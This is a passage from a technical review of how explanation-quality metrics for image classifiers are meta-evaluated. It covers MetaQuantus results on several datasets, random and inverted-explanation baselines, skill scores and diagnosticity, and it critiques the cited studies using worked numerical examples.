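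Hedström and colleagues report the highest scores for the robustness and randomisation families and the lowest for complexity. This holds on average, but on ImageNet the complexity metrics average 0.60, ahead of faithfulness (0.59) and localisation (0.56). They suggest that robustness and randomisation metrics do well because they already include some randomness, such as sampling several small changes to the input. That can't be the full reason, because Faithfulness Correlation also samples at random but comes last on ImageNet. Repeating the explanation ten times and keeping the worst case may help the robustness metrics, because a small change in the image then has less influence on the result.

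The faithfulness metrics have the least steady rankings. On MNIST, Pixel-Flipping keeps a method's rank in 29.9% of cases, compared with 93.7% for Random Logit. The chance level is 16.7%, since there are six attribution methods. Pixel-Flipping reaches 70.7% on ImageNet, though the chance level is also higher there. Hedström and colleagues link the unsteadiness to these metrics' known sensitivity to their settings. But the benchmark held the settings fixed, so the random values that replace the pixels are a more direct explanation.

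They still advise against dropping faithfulness metrics in favour of steadier ones. Entropy is easy to calculate and ranks methods with almost perfect consistency, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the model. They recommend using several families of metrics together, partly because improving one quality of an explanation can worsen another. For example, a faithful explanation may be too complicated for its reader.

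They also tested whether metrics from one family behave alike by correlating pairs of metrics on the four scores that make up MC. The correlations were higher within families than between them, though they varied widely. Earlier researchers had correlated the metrics' actual scores and found little agreement, especially among faithfulness metrics. The two results are compatible because metrics with similar noise resilience and reactivity scores respond to noise in similar ways but may still rank explanations differently.

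### Large masks and the localisation metrics

The Pointing-Game and Relevance Mass Accuracy react weakly to disruption, which surprised Hedström and colleagues because noisy images usually produce scattered attributions. They explain that if the mask covers most of the image, even a scattered map will have much of its attribution inside the mask. The masks are boxes that cover 25% of the image for the pasted digits, and about 35%, but up to 64%, for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Consistent with this explanation, the Pointing-Game has its best result on the pasted digits, with an MC of 0.873 in the input test, compared with 0.672 on MNIST.

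Mask size alone cannot explain the MNIST result. If strong noise moved the highest attribution to a random pixel, that pixel would land inside a mask covering 35% of the image in all five repetitions only 0.5% of the time (0.35⁵). One miss is enough to lower the average below 1, so nearly every map that started with a score of 1 should get worse. Even with a mask covering 64% of the image, 89% of these maps should get worse. In the benchmark, only 10.8% of the Pointing-Game's scores on MNIST got worse. Unless very few of the original maps scored 1, the top pixel must have stayed inside the mask.

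One possible reason is that the noise doesn't hide the digit. If the background is 0 and the strokes are 1, adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each pixel leaves every stroke pixel at least as bright as every background pixel. When the digit is pasted on a photograph, the same noise mixes it with its surroundings. The pasted digits may therefore produce more reactive scores because of their backgrounds or the different network, as well as their smaller masks.

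The model test gives stronger evidence against the mask account. With the same pasted digits and masks, the Pointing-Game gets a reversed IAC of 1.000 when the noise is in the images and 0.013 when it is in the weights. On Fashion-MNIST, as on MNIST, its four scores in the model test are exactly those of a constant metric. Earlier we saw that, on MNIST, metrics that look only at the map gave the same average p-values under weak and strong weight noise, as if the noise had never reached the maps. The same pattern appears on the other datasets:

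| Average p-value in the model test | ImageNet, weak noise | ImageNet, strong noise | Pasted digits, weak noise | Pasted digits, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 0.588 | 0.555 | 0.626 | 0.687 |
| Entropy | 0.221 | 0.208 | 0.062 | 0.072 |
| Pointing-Game | 0.868 | 0.898 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.558 | 0.524 | 0.640 | 0.694 |
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.515 | 0.000 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
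| Max-Sensitivity | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.582 | 0.008 |

The strong noise has 2,000 times the spread of the weak noise, yet the first four metrics barely distinguish the two on either dataset. It seems safer to judge the complexity and localisation metrics by the input test alone until someone checks that their maps came from the noisy network. On ImageNet, that would move Sparseness up to second place, behind the Model Parameter Randomisation Test.

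### Comparing network architectures

Hedström and colleagues repeated part of the ImageNet benchmark on two transformers, ViT (Vision Transformer) and SWIN, to see whether the results depend on the type of network. ResNets slide small filters across an image, whereas transformers divide it into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others.

The researchers compared four localisation metrics on the three networks, with Saliency and GradientSHAP as the attribution methods. The metrics were the Pointing-Game, Relevance Mass Accuracy, Top-K Intersection and Relevance Rank Accuracy. Top-K Intersection is the share of the K highest attributions that lie inside the mask, and Relevance Rank Accuracy is the same measure with K set to the number of pixels in the mask. The Pointing-Game did poorly on all three networks, Relevance Mass Accuracy generally did better, and Top-K Intersection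 and Relevance Rank Accuracy were narrowly ahead. In a separate comparison of complexity metrics, Sparseness beat entropy on all three networks. The researchers conclude that a metric's strengths and weaknesses may persist across architectures.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. All six metrics in the comparison use only the map and, for localisation, a mask, and the model test seems not to work for these metrics. If the noise doesn't reach the maps, the metrics will look unreactive on any architecture, which will make half of each result similar across architectures. The comparison also leaves out the faithfulness and robustness metrics, which run the network to compute a score and so could depend more on its architecture.

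### Revisions of the parameter randomisation test

The Model Parameter Randomisation Test came second on ImageNet but only sixth of ten on MNIST. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposes two new versions of it, partly because the original test favours noisy maps. The original counts dissimilar maps as good, and two noisy maps are dissimilar whatever the networks do, so a method with noisy maps gets a good result without responding to the weights. Gradient-based methods often produce noisy maps because the derivatives of a deep network can change abruptly between neighbouring images.

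The smooth version removes much of this noise before making the comparison. It adds slight random noise to the image, explains the noisy copy and repeats this N times. It then averages the N maps, once for the trained network and once for the randomised one, and compares the two averages:

q = ρ((1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ, (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the trained network's explanation of the i-th noisy copy, êᵢ is the randomised network's explanation of the same copy, and ρ is a similarity measure. The paper recommends N = 50 because larger values change the results little and take more computation.

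On ImageNet, Saliency and SmoothGrad score worse on the smoothed test because the similarity between each method's two maps rises strongly. Scores barely change for methods such as Guided Backpropagation, a variant of Gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Some of the gradient methods' earlier advantage therefore came from noise. The gap between the best and worst attribution methods shrinks only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a network called VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

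The efficient version drops the similarity measure altogether. It randomises the whole network at once and calculates how much the complexity ξ of the explanation rises:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e))/ξ(e)

To calculate ξ, it sorts the attributions into bins by value and takes the entropy of the shares in each bin. Suppose the trained network's map has 100 pixels, with 85 in the bin around zero and 5 in each of three others. Its entropy is 0.59. If the randomised network's map has 40 pixels in the first bin and 20 in each of the others, its entropy is 1.33, and q is about 1.27. A positive q is considered good, on the assumption that a network with random weights has no information to explain and should produce a more disordered map.

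The binned entropy ignores where the pixels are. If randomising the network moved the bright region to the opposite corner of the image and left the values unchanged, q would be 0 even though the explanation had changed completely. The test also shares an assumption with the reactivity test. In a linear model, an exact explanation follows the weights, and random weights can easily be more concentrated than the trained ones. The explanation would then become simpler after randomisation, and a correct method would get a negative score.

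The paper reports that both versions improve the reliability of the test. Klotz and colleagues measured an MC of 0.68 for the efficient version in their own study. The original version has MCs between 0.570 and 0.697 in the 2023 benchmark, but the two studies used different images, networks and attribution methods, so we can't tell from these numbers how much the revision helped. Subtracting the score of an inverted explanation, as Eiras-Franco and colleagues proposed, can also raise a metric's MC.

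Hedström has also built a new metric, although the 2023 paper said the field needed tests for existing metrics more than another metric. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) propose GEF (Generalised Explanation Faithfulness), a faithfulness metric that needs no threshold, in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*. They argue that current metrics don't account for the curved, non-linear way a network maps inputs to outputs. They compared interpretability methods on text, images and tables, whereas the 2023 benchmark covered only images.

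### A test on satellite images

Klotz and colleagues ran the most extensive of these later tests, on three collections of satellite and aerial photographs. BigEarthNet covers ten European countries at a resolution of 10 metres and records ten bands of light, including some invisible to people. DeepGlobe shows parts of Thailand, Indonesia and India at 0.5 metres, and Five Billion Pixels shows parts of China at 4 metres. An image can have several labels, such as forest and water, and the collections average between 1.71 and 2.95 labels per image.

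They trained a ResNet-50 on the first collection and a ResNet-18 on each of the others, and explained the predictions with Occlusion, GradCAM, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and LIME. LIME hides different segments of an image and fits a simple model to the network's responses. They ran MetaQuantus on 512 images, again with five perturbations and three runs. They used normally distributed noise for the input test because it resembles real sensor noise.

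The table below gives each metric's mean MC over the three collections. The last column shows the range over the 2023 study's four datasets for the same metric, or for the most similar metric where the two studies differ. With five attribution methods, random numbers would get an MC of 0.425.

| Metric on satellite images | MC | 2023 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.79 | 0.615–0.741 |
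| Average Sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.610–0.649 (Max-Sensitivity) |
| Efficient parameter randomisation | 0.68 | 0.570–0.697 (original version) |
| Entropy | 0.63 | 0.516–0.562 |
| Random Logit | 0.60 | 0.604–0.713 |
| Iterative Removal of Features | 0.60 | 0.604–0.698 (Pixel-Flipping) |
| Sparseness | 0.57 | 0.536–0.636 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.56 | 0.480–0.562 (Faithfulness Correlation) |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | 0.52 | 0.538–0.580 (Relevance Mass Accuracy, three datasets) |
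| Top-K Intersection | 0.51 | 0.537–0.687 (Pointing-Game) |

The localisation metrics score barely above 0.5 because the mask covers every pixel when one class, such as farmland, fills the image. Top-K Intersection is then 1 for any map, so it behaves like the constant metric, with high noise resilience and almost no reactivity. The effect is most visible on DeepGlobe, which has the fewest labels per image.

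Klotz and colleagues give a similar reason for the weak faithfulness results. When farmland covers most of the picture, removing the most important part leaves plenty of other farmland, and the network's confidence hardly falls. In one example, it was still 0.64 after they removed the half of the pixels with the highest attributions.

Iterative Removal of Features splits an image into segments, removes the most important first and tracks how much certainty remains. In the reactivity test on BigEarthNet, it has a reversed IAC of 1.0 and an IEC of 0.01. On the reversed scale, the 1.0 means that the scores shifted consistently under disruption, although Klotz and colleagues take it to mean that they stayed the same. The IEC of 0.01 shows that almost none got worse. Either the metric gave the disrupted explanations better scores, or the software had the wrong direction for "better". Such a mistake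 is possible because the metric's formula averages the remaining certainty, which should be low for a good explanation, while the text describing the metric treats a high score as good. If the direction was wrong, correcting it could add up to 0.245 to the metric's MC on that dataset.

They also tried four settings of this metric on BigEarthNet. Replacing segments with their mean value and removing the least important first gave an MC of 0.75. Removing the most important first gave 0.64 with the mean, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with random values. Black is a poor choice for these images because some bands, such as near-infrared, always record some radiation, so setting them to zero produces an unrealistic image. Hedström and colleagues had found only small differences between 12 settings of Faithfulness Correlation. The settings matter more here, where the removal covers large parts of the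 image.

Klotz and colleagues recommend using MetaQuantus to choose the most reliable metrics, then using those metrics to select an attribution method. In their own results, however, the two best metrics by MC are Local Lipschitz Estimate and Average Sensitivity, and one ranked DeepLIFT first while the other ranked it last. A researcher who followed the advice would still have to decide which of the two to rely on.

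Despite its high MC, Average Sensitivity also failed in a more basic way. On DeepGlobe and Five Billion Pixels, it rated maps of random numbers as more stable than the maps of all five attribution methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had similarly found that, with a decision tree, Average Sensitivity and Max-Sensitivity both gave random maps near-perfect scores. Their result might have come from the units of the images. Klotz and colleagues compared random and real maps on the same images, which makes that explanation less likely.

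### Findings that recur and findings that depend on the data

In both studies, robustness and randomisation metrics have the highest MC scores and the correlation-based faithfulness metrics score near the bottom. Localisation metrics react poorly when the object or class fills much of the image. These results have appeared on seven datasets, but the tests were not fully independent, because Klotz and colleagues used modified versions of the same two software packages as Hedström and colleagues. A fault in the model test or in the direction of a metric would therefore affect both studies.

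The ranking of two metrics from the same family is less stable. Sparseness scores higher than entropy on all four 2023 datasets but lower on the satellite images (0.57 against 0.63). Klotz and colleagues had warned that Sparseness penalises accurate maps of classes that cover a whole image. The better randomisation metric also differs between ImageNet and the three smaller datasets. A localisation metric can rank among the worst on one set of images and get the highest MC in the input test on another, as the Pointing-Game does on the pasted digits.

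A published MC score is therefore a poor substitute for running the tests on one's own images and network. Klotz and colleagues call the tests computationally demanding, mainly because some metrics and attribution methods run the network many times. In their set-up, one metric has to score 512 images × 5 methods × 5 perturbations × 2 noise strengths × 2 tests × 3 runs, or 153,600 perturbed explanations. To score these, Local Lipschitz Estimate needs another 1.5 million explanations if it uses the ten sampled changes that Hedström and colleagues used. A fifth of those 1.5 million are Occlusion maps. On images of 120 × 120 pixels, Klotz and colleagues' settings move the patch through 64 positions, so these maps alone require about 20 million runs of the network.

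## Random explanations as a reference point

A metric that returns the same scores every time gets an MC of 0.5, so an MC value is hard to judge without a reference point. The scores that metrics give to explanations are also hard to judge on their own. For example, how good a Pixel-Flipping score of 9.67 is, where lower is better, depends on the model. In the toy linear model with weights of 10, 9 and 1, it is the score of an explanation that ranks the nearly irrelevant third feature above the second, and two of the six possible orders do better. In a linear model with weights of 7, 7 and 6, it is the best possible score.

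A fixed scale does not solve this. Sparseness runs from 0 to nearly 1, but a map of random numbers between 0 and 1 scores about 0.33. The Occlusion map that covered the satellite image of a forest evenly scored 0.08, which is lower than the random map.

A random explainer provides the missing reference. It assigns importance at random, without using the image or the network, so any advantage a method has over it should come from information about them. Researchers have used this idea in several ways, and the details of the implementation matter more than they seem to.

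### One random map per image

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared 14 attribution methods with a random one on eight image datasets, ranging from MNIST digits to large photographs. They used 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. For each image, they generated one map of random numbers between 0 and 1 and scored it along with the methods' maps. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether each method's scores differed from the random maps' scores on the same images. If the p-value was below 0.01, they reported the median difference, scaled so that the best method on each metric got 1.

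On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most methods beat the random maps on nearly every metric. On large photographs, GradCAM and Kernel SHAP did well on some metrics, and DeepLIFT and its relatives on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest this is because the first two produce coarse maps and the others produce fine-grained ones.

With 256 images, the significance test is easy to pass. A method that beat the random map on 60% of them would get a p-value of about 0.001 from a simple count of wins and losses. The scaling also hides the absolute size of the lead, since median leads of 0.002 and 0.001 become 1 and 0.5, just as leads of 0.2 and 0.1 do.

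Comparison with random maps is also of little use for deciding which of two good methods is better. A reasonable method should beat noise on almost every image, so its share of wins soon reaches 100%. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the best methods directly. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's maps over several reference images, had very similar results to DeepLIFT against the random maps. When the two were compared directly, DeepSHAP scored better on 60–80% of ImageNet images for most metrics, but DeepLIFT won on most MNIST images.

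### Skill scores

Weather forecasters rate a forecast by how much of the distance between a simple reference forecast and a perfect one it covers. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied this idea to explanations:

S = (q − q_r)/(q* − q_r)

Here q is the method's score, q_r the random map's score and q* the perfect score, which is 0 or 1 depending on the metric. A skill of 0 means the method scores no better than the random map, and 1 means its score is perfect. The correction for chance that we applied to MC has the same form.

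The researchers trained networks to assign maps of yearly temperatures, simulated by a climate model for 1920 to 2080, to the right decade. They scored each attribution method with two metrics per property, averaging over 50 samples. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Input×Gradient had high skill in robustness, faithfulness and complexity but low skill in randomisation. Gradient, SmoothGrad and two related methods were as robust, but had low skill in faithfulness and complexity and high skill in randomisation.

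On the two robustness metrics, every method's skill was between 0.85 and 0.93. A perfect score on these metrics is 0, so each method's score was 7% to 15% of the random map's. All the methods were far more stable than the random map, but their skill values were too similar to choose between them.

The formula assumes that a perfect score is possible, which often isn't true. In the toy model with weights of 10, 9 and 1, random orders have an average Pixel-Flipping score of 10.00 and the best order scores 7.00, so the best possible skill is only 0.30. In the model with weights of 7, 7 and 6, the random average is also 10.00, but the best possible skill is 0.03. We can use skill to compare methods on the same image, but a low skill may only mean that the order of removal hardly matters for that image.

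The kind of random map also has to suit the metric. Bommer and colleagues want a reference that violates the assumptions behind each property as strongly as possible. For robustness, this is a map that changes completely every time the metric requires a new explanation. That map would not work for the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, because two fresh random maps have a correlation of about 0, the best possible score, and the formula would then divide by roughly zero. The reference for that test should be a map that never changes.

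### Random maps and large masks

A random reference is useful for interpreting localisation metrics. A random map spreads its top-ranked pixels evenly over the image, so its expected score on Relevance Rank Accuracy, Top-K Intersection and the Pointing-Game equals the share of the image that the mask covers.

A random map scores 0.25 on average when the mask covers a quarter of the image, and 0.64 when it covers 64%. A real map that scores 0.60 with the small mask has a skill of 0.47, while one that scores 0.80 with the large mask has a skill of 0.44. The second map has a much higher raw score, but the two do about equally well relative to a random map.

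When farmland fills a whole satellite image, every explanation map scores 1, so the skill is 0 divided by 0. The skill should be undefined here because the metric gives good and bad maps the same score, and researchers should leave such images out of the average.

### When noise beats a real method

A random map sometimes scores better than a real one. In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) explained two networks that classify short videos and found that random maps did better than GradCAM under the Deletion metric.

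They removed the top 20% of pixels from one video according to each map. To a person, the randomly thinned video was easier to recognise than the one without GradCAM's top regions, but the network's certainty fell further on the random version. The researchers concluded that scattered holes act like an adversarial input, which misleads a network without hiding the content. A map therefore scores well on deletion if removing its top pixels damages the image in a way the network can't handle, even if those pixels are unimportant.

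This led them to a measure of a metric's reliability, α. It assumes that reasonable methods beat random maps and that a metric ranks methods similarly on different videos:

α = Σ w_p w_q ρ_pq / Σ w_p w_q

The sums run over all pairs of videos p and q. ρ_pq is the correlation between the two videos' rankings of the methods, and w_p is the share of methods that beat the random map on video p. Suppose all the methods beat the random map on video 1, 80% do on video 2 and 20% do on video 3. If the correlations are 0.6 for videos 1 and 2, 0.5 for 1 and 3, and −0.1 for 2 and 3, α is 0.49, compared with a plain average of 0.33. Video 3 counts for less because so few methods beat the random map on it, which makes its scores look untrustworthy.

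The weights affect α only if they differ between videos. If random maps beat 80% of the methods on every video, every w is 0.2, the weights cancel, and α is just the average correlation. A metric that consistently scores noise above most real methods could therefore get a high α. Reporting the average share of methods that beat random alongside α would reveal this.

Deletion was much less reliable than Insertion, so Li and colleagues dropped it and used Insertion for their main comparison. With one network on a dataset of human actions, random maps scored 0.21 on Insertion and ten real methods scored between 0.53 and 0.80, which gives skills of 0.41 to 0.75. With the other network on a dataset of people handling objects, random maps scored 0.12 and real methods 0.20 to 0.25, which gives skills of 0.09 to 0.15. That network classified 42% of the videos correctly, so its certainty in the right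 class was probably often low, whatever the map.

Dropping every metric that scores random maps above real methods would be circular, because researchers could not then use the remaining metrics to test whether the methods beat random maps. The still-recognisable video gave Li and colleagues independent evidence against Deletion. Their preferred metric, Insertion, also has a weakness, since Picard and colleagues found that most of its score can come from unnatural images.

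### Dummy explainers among real ones

Stassin and colleagues placed three dummy explainers among nine real methods and checked where 14 metrics ranked them. The dummies, which do not use the network being explained, were a random map, a Sobel filter that marks the edges in an image, and a Gaussian that puts the same smooth bright spot in the centre of every image. They tested two networks on 2,000 ImageNet images and one network on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

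The researchers first worked out how each dummy explanation should rank on each kind of metric. The Gaussian should do badly on complexity because it spreads attribution widely, and it did. Sobel and the Gaussian should do badly on the randomisation metrics because neither changes when the network or the class does, and both did. But the random map ranked well on these metrics because it changes every time. A randomisation metric therefore cannot distinguish an explanation that responds to the network from one that changes on every run. Repeating the explanation with the network and class unchanged would identify the second kind.

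The Gaussian is the best possible explainer by Max-Sensitivity and Average Sensitivity, since a map that never changes is perfectly stable. Both metrics ranked it best, and ranked the random map and Sobel poorly. Local Lipschitz Estimate put Sobel among the best methods, which Stassin and colleagues consider inconsistent with the metric's purpose. However, Sobel may be more stable than the gradient methods by this measure, even though it explains nothing about the network. An edge filter computes differences between neighbouring pixels, so its output changes roughly in proportion to the image, while a network's gradient can jump when the image barely changes.

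The faithfulness metrics did worst. None of them consistently ranked all three dummies poorly across the networks and datasets. With the ImageNet network ResNet-50, both Pixel-Flipping and its patch-based version, Selectivity, ranked random maps well. One monotonicity metric, which adds features in order of importance and checks how often the network's certainty rises, ranked the Gaussian best on one dataset and worst on another.

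The random map's good rank is the most worrying result. The other two dummies also ignore the network, but they reflect where objects usually are. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a bright spot there may cover the pixels that matter, and many objects have strong edges. A faithfulness metric that gives such a map a decent score may be correct for that image. Gevaert and colleagues suggest using an edge detector as a reference for this kind of reason, since the choice of reference depends on the use. A map that beats noise contains some information about what matters, but it has to beat an edge detector to show that it contains more than the outlines of the picture.

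### Testing the stability measures

When Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested Max-Sensitivity, the exact explanations of a decision tree got a perfect score of 0.000, but random noise also got a near-perfect 0.011, although they expected 1.0. The scores for Average Sensitivity were almost the same, at 0.000 and 0.010.

The Perfect Explanation Test uses a decision tree trained on 50,000 synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles on textured backgrounds to predict a number calculated from the shapes. The tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no splits, each on a single pixel, so the path shows which pixels it used. A pixel's importance is the total amount by which its splits reduced impurity, or how mixed the outcomes are. The Random Output Test replaces the explanation with normally distributed noise and the prediction with a random number.

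The first test is easier to pass than it looks, because a tree's explanation changes only when a pixel crosses one of the thresholds on the image's path through the tree. Most tiny changes therefore leave the explanation the same. If a change did cross a threshold, the true explanation would change and the correct score would no longer be 0. The second test is needed because a metric that always returned 0 would also pass the first.

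As noted earlier, Max-Sensitivity can exceed 1, and the 0.011 probably reflects a division by the size of the image. The formula that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues print leaves out this division and would give about 141 for two independent noise maps of 100 × 100 pixels.

They say the instability is hidden because the metrics consider only small changes in the input. This cannot be the cause, because two independent random maps differ by the same amount however close the inputs are.

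It makes more sense to treat 0.011 as a reference than as a failure. A method that scored 0.001 on the same images would have a skill of 0.91, and one that scored 0.010 would be barely more stable than noise. Saifullah and colleagues define Max-Sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation, without dividing, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends the metric for high-stakes uses because it captures the worst case. Both treat lower values as better, but researchers still need to know what noise would score to interpret a low value.

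Even this reference depends on the kind of noise. If we rescale every map so that its average squared attribution is 1, as Hedström and colleagues do, two independent maps of normally distributed noise differ by about 1.41 per pixel. Two maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by only 0.71, because all their values are positive, so the maps partly agree. A real method that produced completely different maps each time, with positive and negative values, would score twice as badly as this second kind of noise. This may partly explain why Klotz and colleagues found random maps more stable than five real methods on two collections of satellite images, though a difference in scale between the maps could have the same effect.

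### The inverted explanation

Ideally, we would know how an explanation's score compares with those of all possible explanations. Pixel-Flipping depends only on the order of the features, so for 10 features there are 10!, or 3,628,800, possible explanations. For an image, there are far too many to try. In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco and colleagues treat a comparison with a random map as a single sample from the distribution of all possible scores. One sample takes little compute but is noisy, and each additional one requires another run of the metric.

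They replace the random map with the explanation's own attributions in reverse order, so that 0.1, −0.1, 9 and 4 become 4, 9, −0.1 and 0.1. The Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is the difference between the two scores:

QGE = Ψ(e) − Ψ(e_inv)

Here e is the explanation and e_inv is its inverse. This formula is for metrics where higher is better, so we reverse the subtraction for Pixel-Flipping as described so far, where lower is better. A positive QGE should mean that the explanation is better than average, a negative one that it is worse, and 0 that it is average. The researchers also want QGE to keep explanations in the order of their original scores and to take little compute, and it needs only two runs of the metric.

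The toy model with weights of 10, 9 and 1 shows why this can work:

| Order of importance | Pixel-Flipping | Inverse | QGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| first, second, third | 7.00 | 13.00 | 6.00 |
| second, first, third | 7.33 | 12.67 | 5.33 |
| first, third, second | 9.67 | 10.33 | 0.67 |
| second, third, first | 10.33 | 9.67 | −0.67 |
| third, first, second | 12.67 | 7.33 | −5.33 |
| third, second, first | 13.00 | 7.00 | −6.00 |

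The last row also shows that a random order isn't the worst possible. Random orders score 10.00 on average, but the worst order, which ranks the features exactly backwards, scores 13.00. A map that scores far worse than random does identify the important features but reverses their ranking, perhaps because of a sign error.

In every row, the two scores add up to 20. When we remove some features from the top of the order and, separately, the remaining features from the top of the inverse order, the two leftover sets together contain each feature once. In a linear model with a baseline of 0, their outputs therefore add up to the full output. QGE is then 20 minus twice the original score, so it ranks explanations exactly as the original score does and equals 0 when that score is average.

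Networks in which features interact don't have this symmetry. Suppose the network that recognises a bird from either its beak or its wing has a third feature, the background. Its output is 1 if the beak or the wing is visible and 0 otherwise. An explanation that ranks the beak first, the background second and the wing third has a Pixel-Flipping score of 0.83, the worst possible. Its inverse also scores 0.83, so QGE is 0, the value for an average explanation, although the average Pixel-Flipping score over all six orders is 0.72.

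QGE doesn't show an explanation's exact rank either. Two explanations at the start of this section scored 9.67, one in the first toy model and one in the model with weights of 7, 7 and 6. Both have a QGE of 0.67, but the first is third best out of six and the second is the best possible.

### How well the inverse preserves the order

Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested this on two small tabular datasets, Avila with 10 features and Glass with 9. For five inputs from each, they scored every possible explanation and compared the ranking by original score with the ranking by QGE. On Avila, QGE put 85% of the pairs of explanations in the right order, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.70 (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order). On Glass, τ was 0.74. Subtracting the average score of random maps did as well only with more than six maps.

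They also report that the QGE values centre on 0, as intended. This would happen with any metric, because inverting an explanation only flips the sign of its QGE. The values over all possible explanations are therefore always symmetric around 0. This doesn't show that an average explanation gets 0, as the bird example makes clear.

The comparison with random maps depends on whether all the explanations of an image share the same map. If they do, as in the work of Gevaert and colleagues, the subtraction lowers all their scores by the same amount, so the order can't change and Kendall's τ would be exactly 1. Comparison with a single random map reached a τ of only about 0.50 on both tables, so each explanation must have had its own map. A τ of 0.50 is close to what we would expect if the noise from the random maps varied as much as the scores themselves. QGE's advantage in keeping the order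 therefore disappears once all the methods share a random map.

On larger datasets the researchers sampled random explanations, 10,000 per input for Pixel-Flipping. On ImageNet, QGE raised τ by 0.11 to 0.15 over a single random map when the explanations ranked blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 when they ranked single pixels. The gains on localisation metrics, measured on a variant of MNIST, were much more uneven:

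| Metric | Gain in τ over one random map |
|---|---|
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.501 |
| Attribution Localisation | 0.500 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | 0.089 |
| Top-K Intersection | 0.015 |

A single random map gives a τ of about 0.5, so a gain of 0.5 means that QGE preserves the order almost perfectly. For Relevance Mass Accuracy, this result follows from testing on random maps. Inverting a map of evenly spread random numbers turns a value of 0.9 into about 0.1, so the attribution inside the mask ends up as far below average as it was above. Real heatmaps often concentrate their attribution on a few pixels, and inverting them moves that attribution to the lowest-ranked pixels, so the order may be less well preserved.

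Top-K Intersection uses only the top pixels. After inversion, these are the pixels that originally ranked last, and their location gives almost no information about where the original top pixels were. The inverse is therefore no better than another random draw.

Faithfulness Correlation gained almost nothing, which Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute to its instability from one run to the next.

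QGE doesn't help in the same way with robustness and randomisation metrics. These metrics require rerunning the attribution method, but a random map is a single finished explanation, so the researchers could not compare the two references on them.

### Reliability with the inverse as reference

Eiras-Franco and colleagues also ran MetaQuantus with both references, using Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient as the attribution methods. These are the MCs on Fashion-MNIST, averaged over the input and model tests:

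| Reference | Pixel-Flipping | Relevance Rank Accuracy | Relevance Mass Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random map | 0.579 | 0.599 | 0.585 |
| Inverted explanation | 0.801 | 0.598 | 0.587 |

Correcting for chance raises Pixel-Flipping from 0.22 to 0.63 but hardly changes the two localisation metrics. The researchers report a similar pattern on ImageNet and say the differences for localisation are not statistically significant.

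Most of the gain for Pixel-Flipping comes from the reactivity IEC. Eiras-Franco and colleagues take this to mean that the metric has become better at telling meaningful inputs and networks from random ones. Part of the gain may have a simpler cause. If a disruption makes the network's output for the original class small everywhere, the Pixel-Flipping scores of an explanation and its inverse both shrink towards 0, and so does the difference between them, whether or not the explanation has become worse.

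For example, halving the linear model's weights to 5, 4.5 and 0.5 lowers the QGE of the correct order from 6.00 to 3.00, even though that order is still the best one. Subtracting the inverse's score does not remove a factor that multiplies both scores, but dividing QGE by the network's output on the intact input would. The result would be 0.30 before and after halving, as it should be, because the explanation is still exact.

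## Discriminative power: telling better explanations from worse

Most reasonable attribution methods beat a random explanation, so choosing between them requires a metric with discriminative power, meaning one that reliably tells better explanations from worse.

Researchers measure discriminative power by varying only the explanation, whereas in the reactivity test they damage the network or the input.

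### How a reactive metric can fail to discriminate

Suppose two attribution methods explain 100 photographs in which the object covers a quarter of the image. The first method puts 90% of its attribution on the object and the second puts 55%. Both place their top pixel on the object in 95 photographs, so both score 0.95 on the Pointing-Game.

If heavy noise scatters the maps so that the top pixel lands anywhere in the image, both scores fall to about 0.25. With five repetitions, nearly all the maps that started with a score of 1 get a worse average, so the reactivity IEC is about 0.95. The Pointing-Game is therefore highly reactive, but it does not distinguish the two methods, whereas Relevance Mass Accuracy gives them 0.90 and 0.55.

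Conversely, in the toy linear model with weights of 10, 9 and 1, Faithfulness Correlation separates the exact explanation from flawed ones but fails the reactivity test when the attribution method is exact.

A test of discriminative power needs explanations whose order of quality is known, so researchers have tried to build pairs in which one explanation is worse by construction.

### Real explanations against random ones

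Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced a measure called diagnosticity. It is the probability that a metric F gives explanation u a better score than explanation v when u really is more faithful:

D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

Here u ≻ v means that explanation u is more faithful than v, and u ≻_F v means that the metric F gives u the better score. If F gives the more faithful explanation the better score in 750 of 1,000 pairs, D is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

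Chan and colleagues acknowledge a paradox in the definition. Estimating D requires pairs whose order is already known, but people use faithfulness metrics because they don't know the order. The researchers therefore use pairs in which u is very likely to be better, with a probability of error below some small ε. They prove that the estimate is then off by less than ε, because the mislabelled pairs can only move the average by that much. For example, if a metric picks the more faithful explanation 80% of the time and 5% of the pairs have the wrong label, its measured diagnosticity is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.77.

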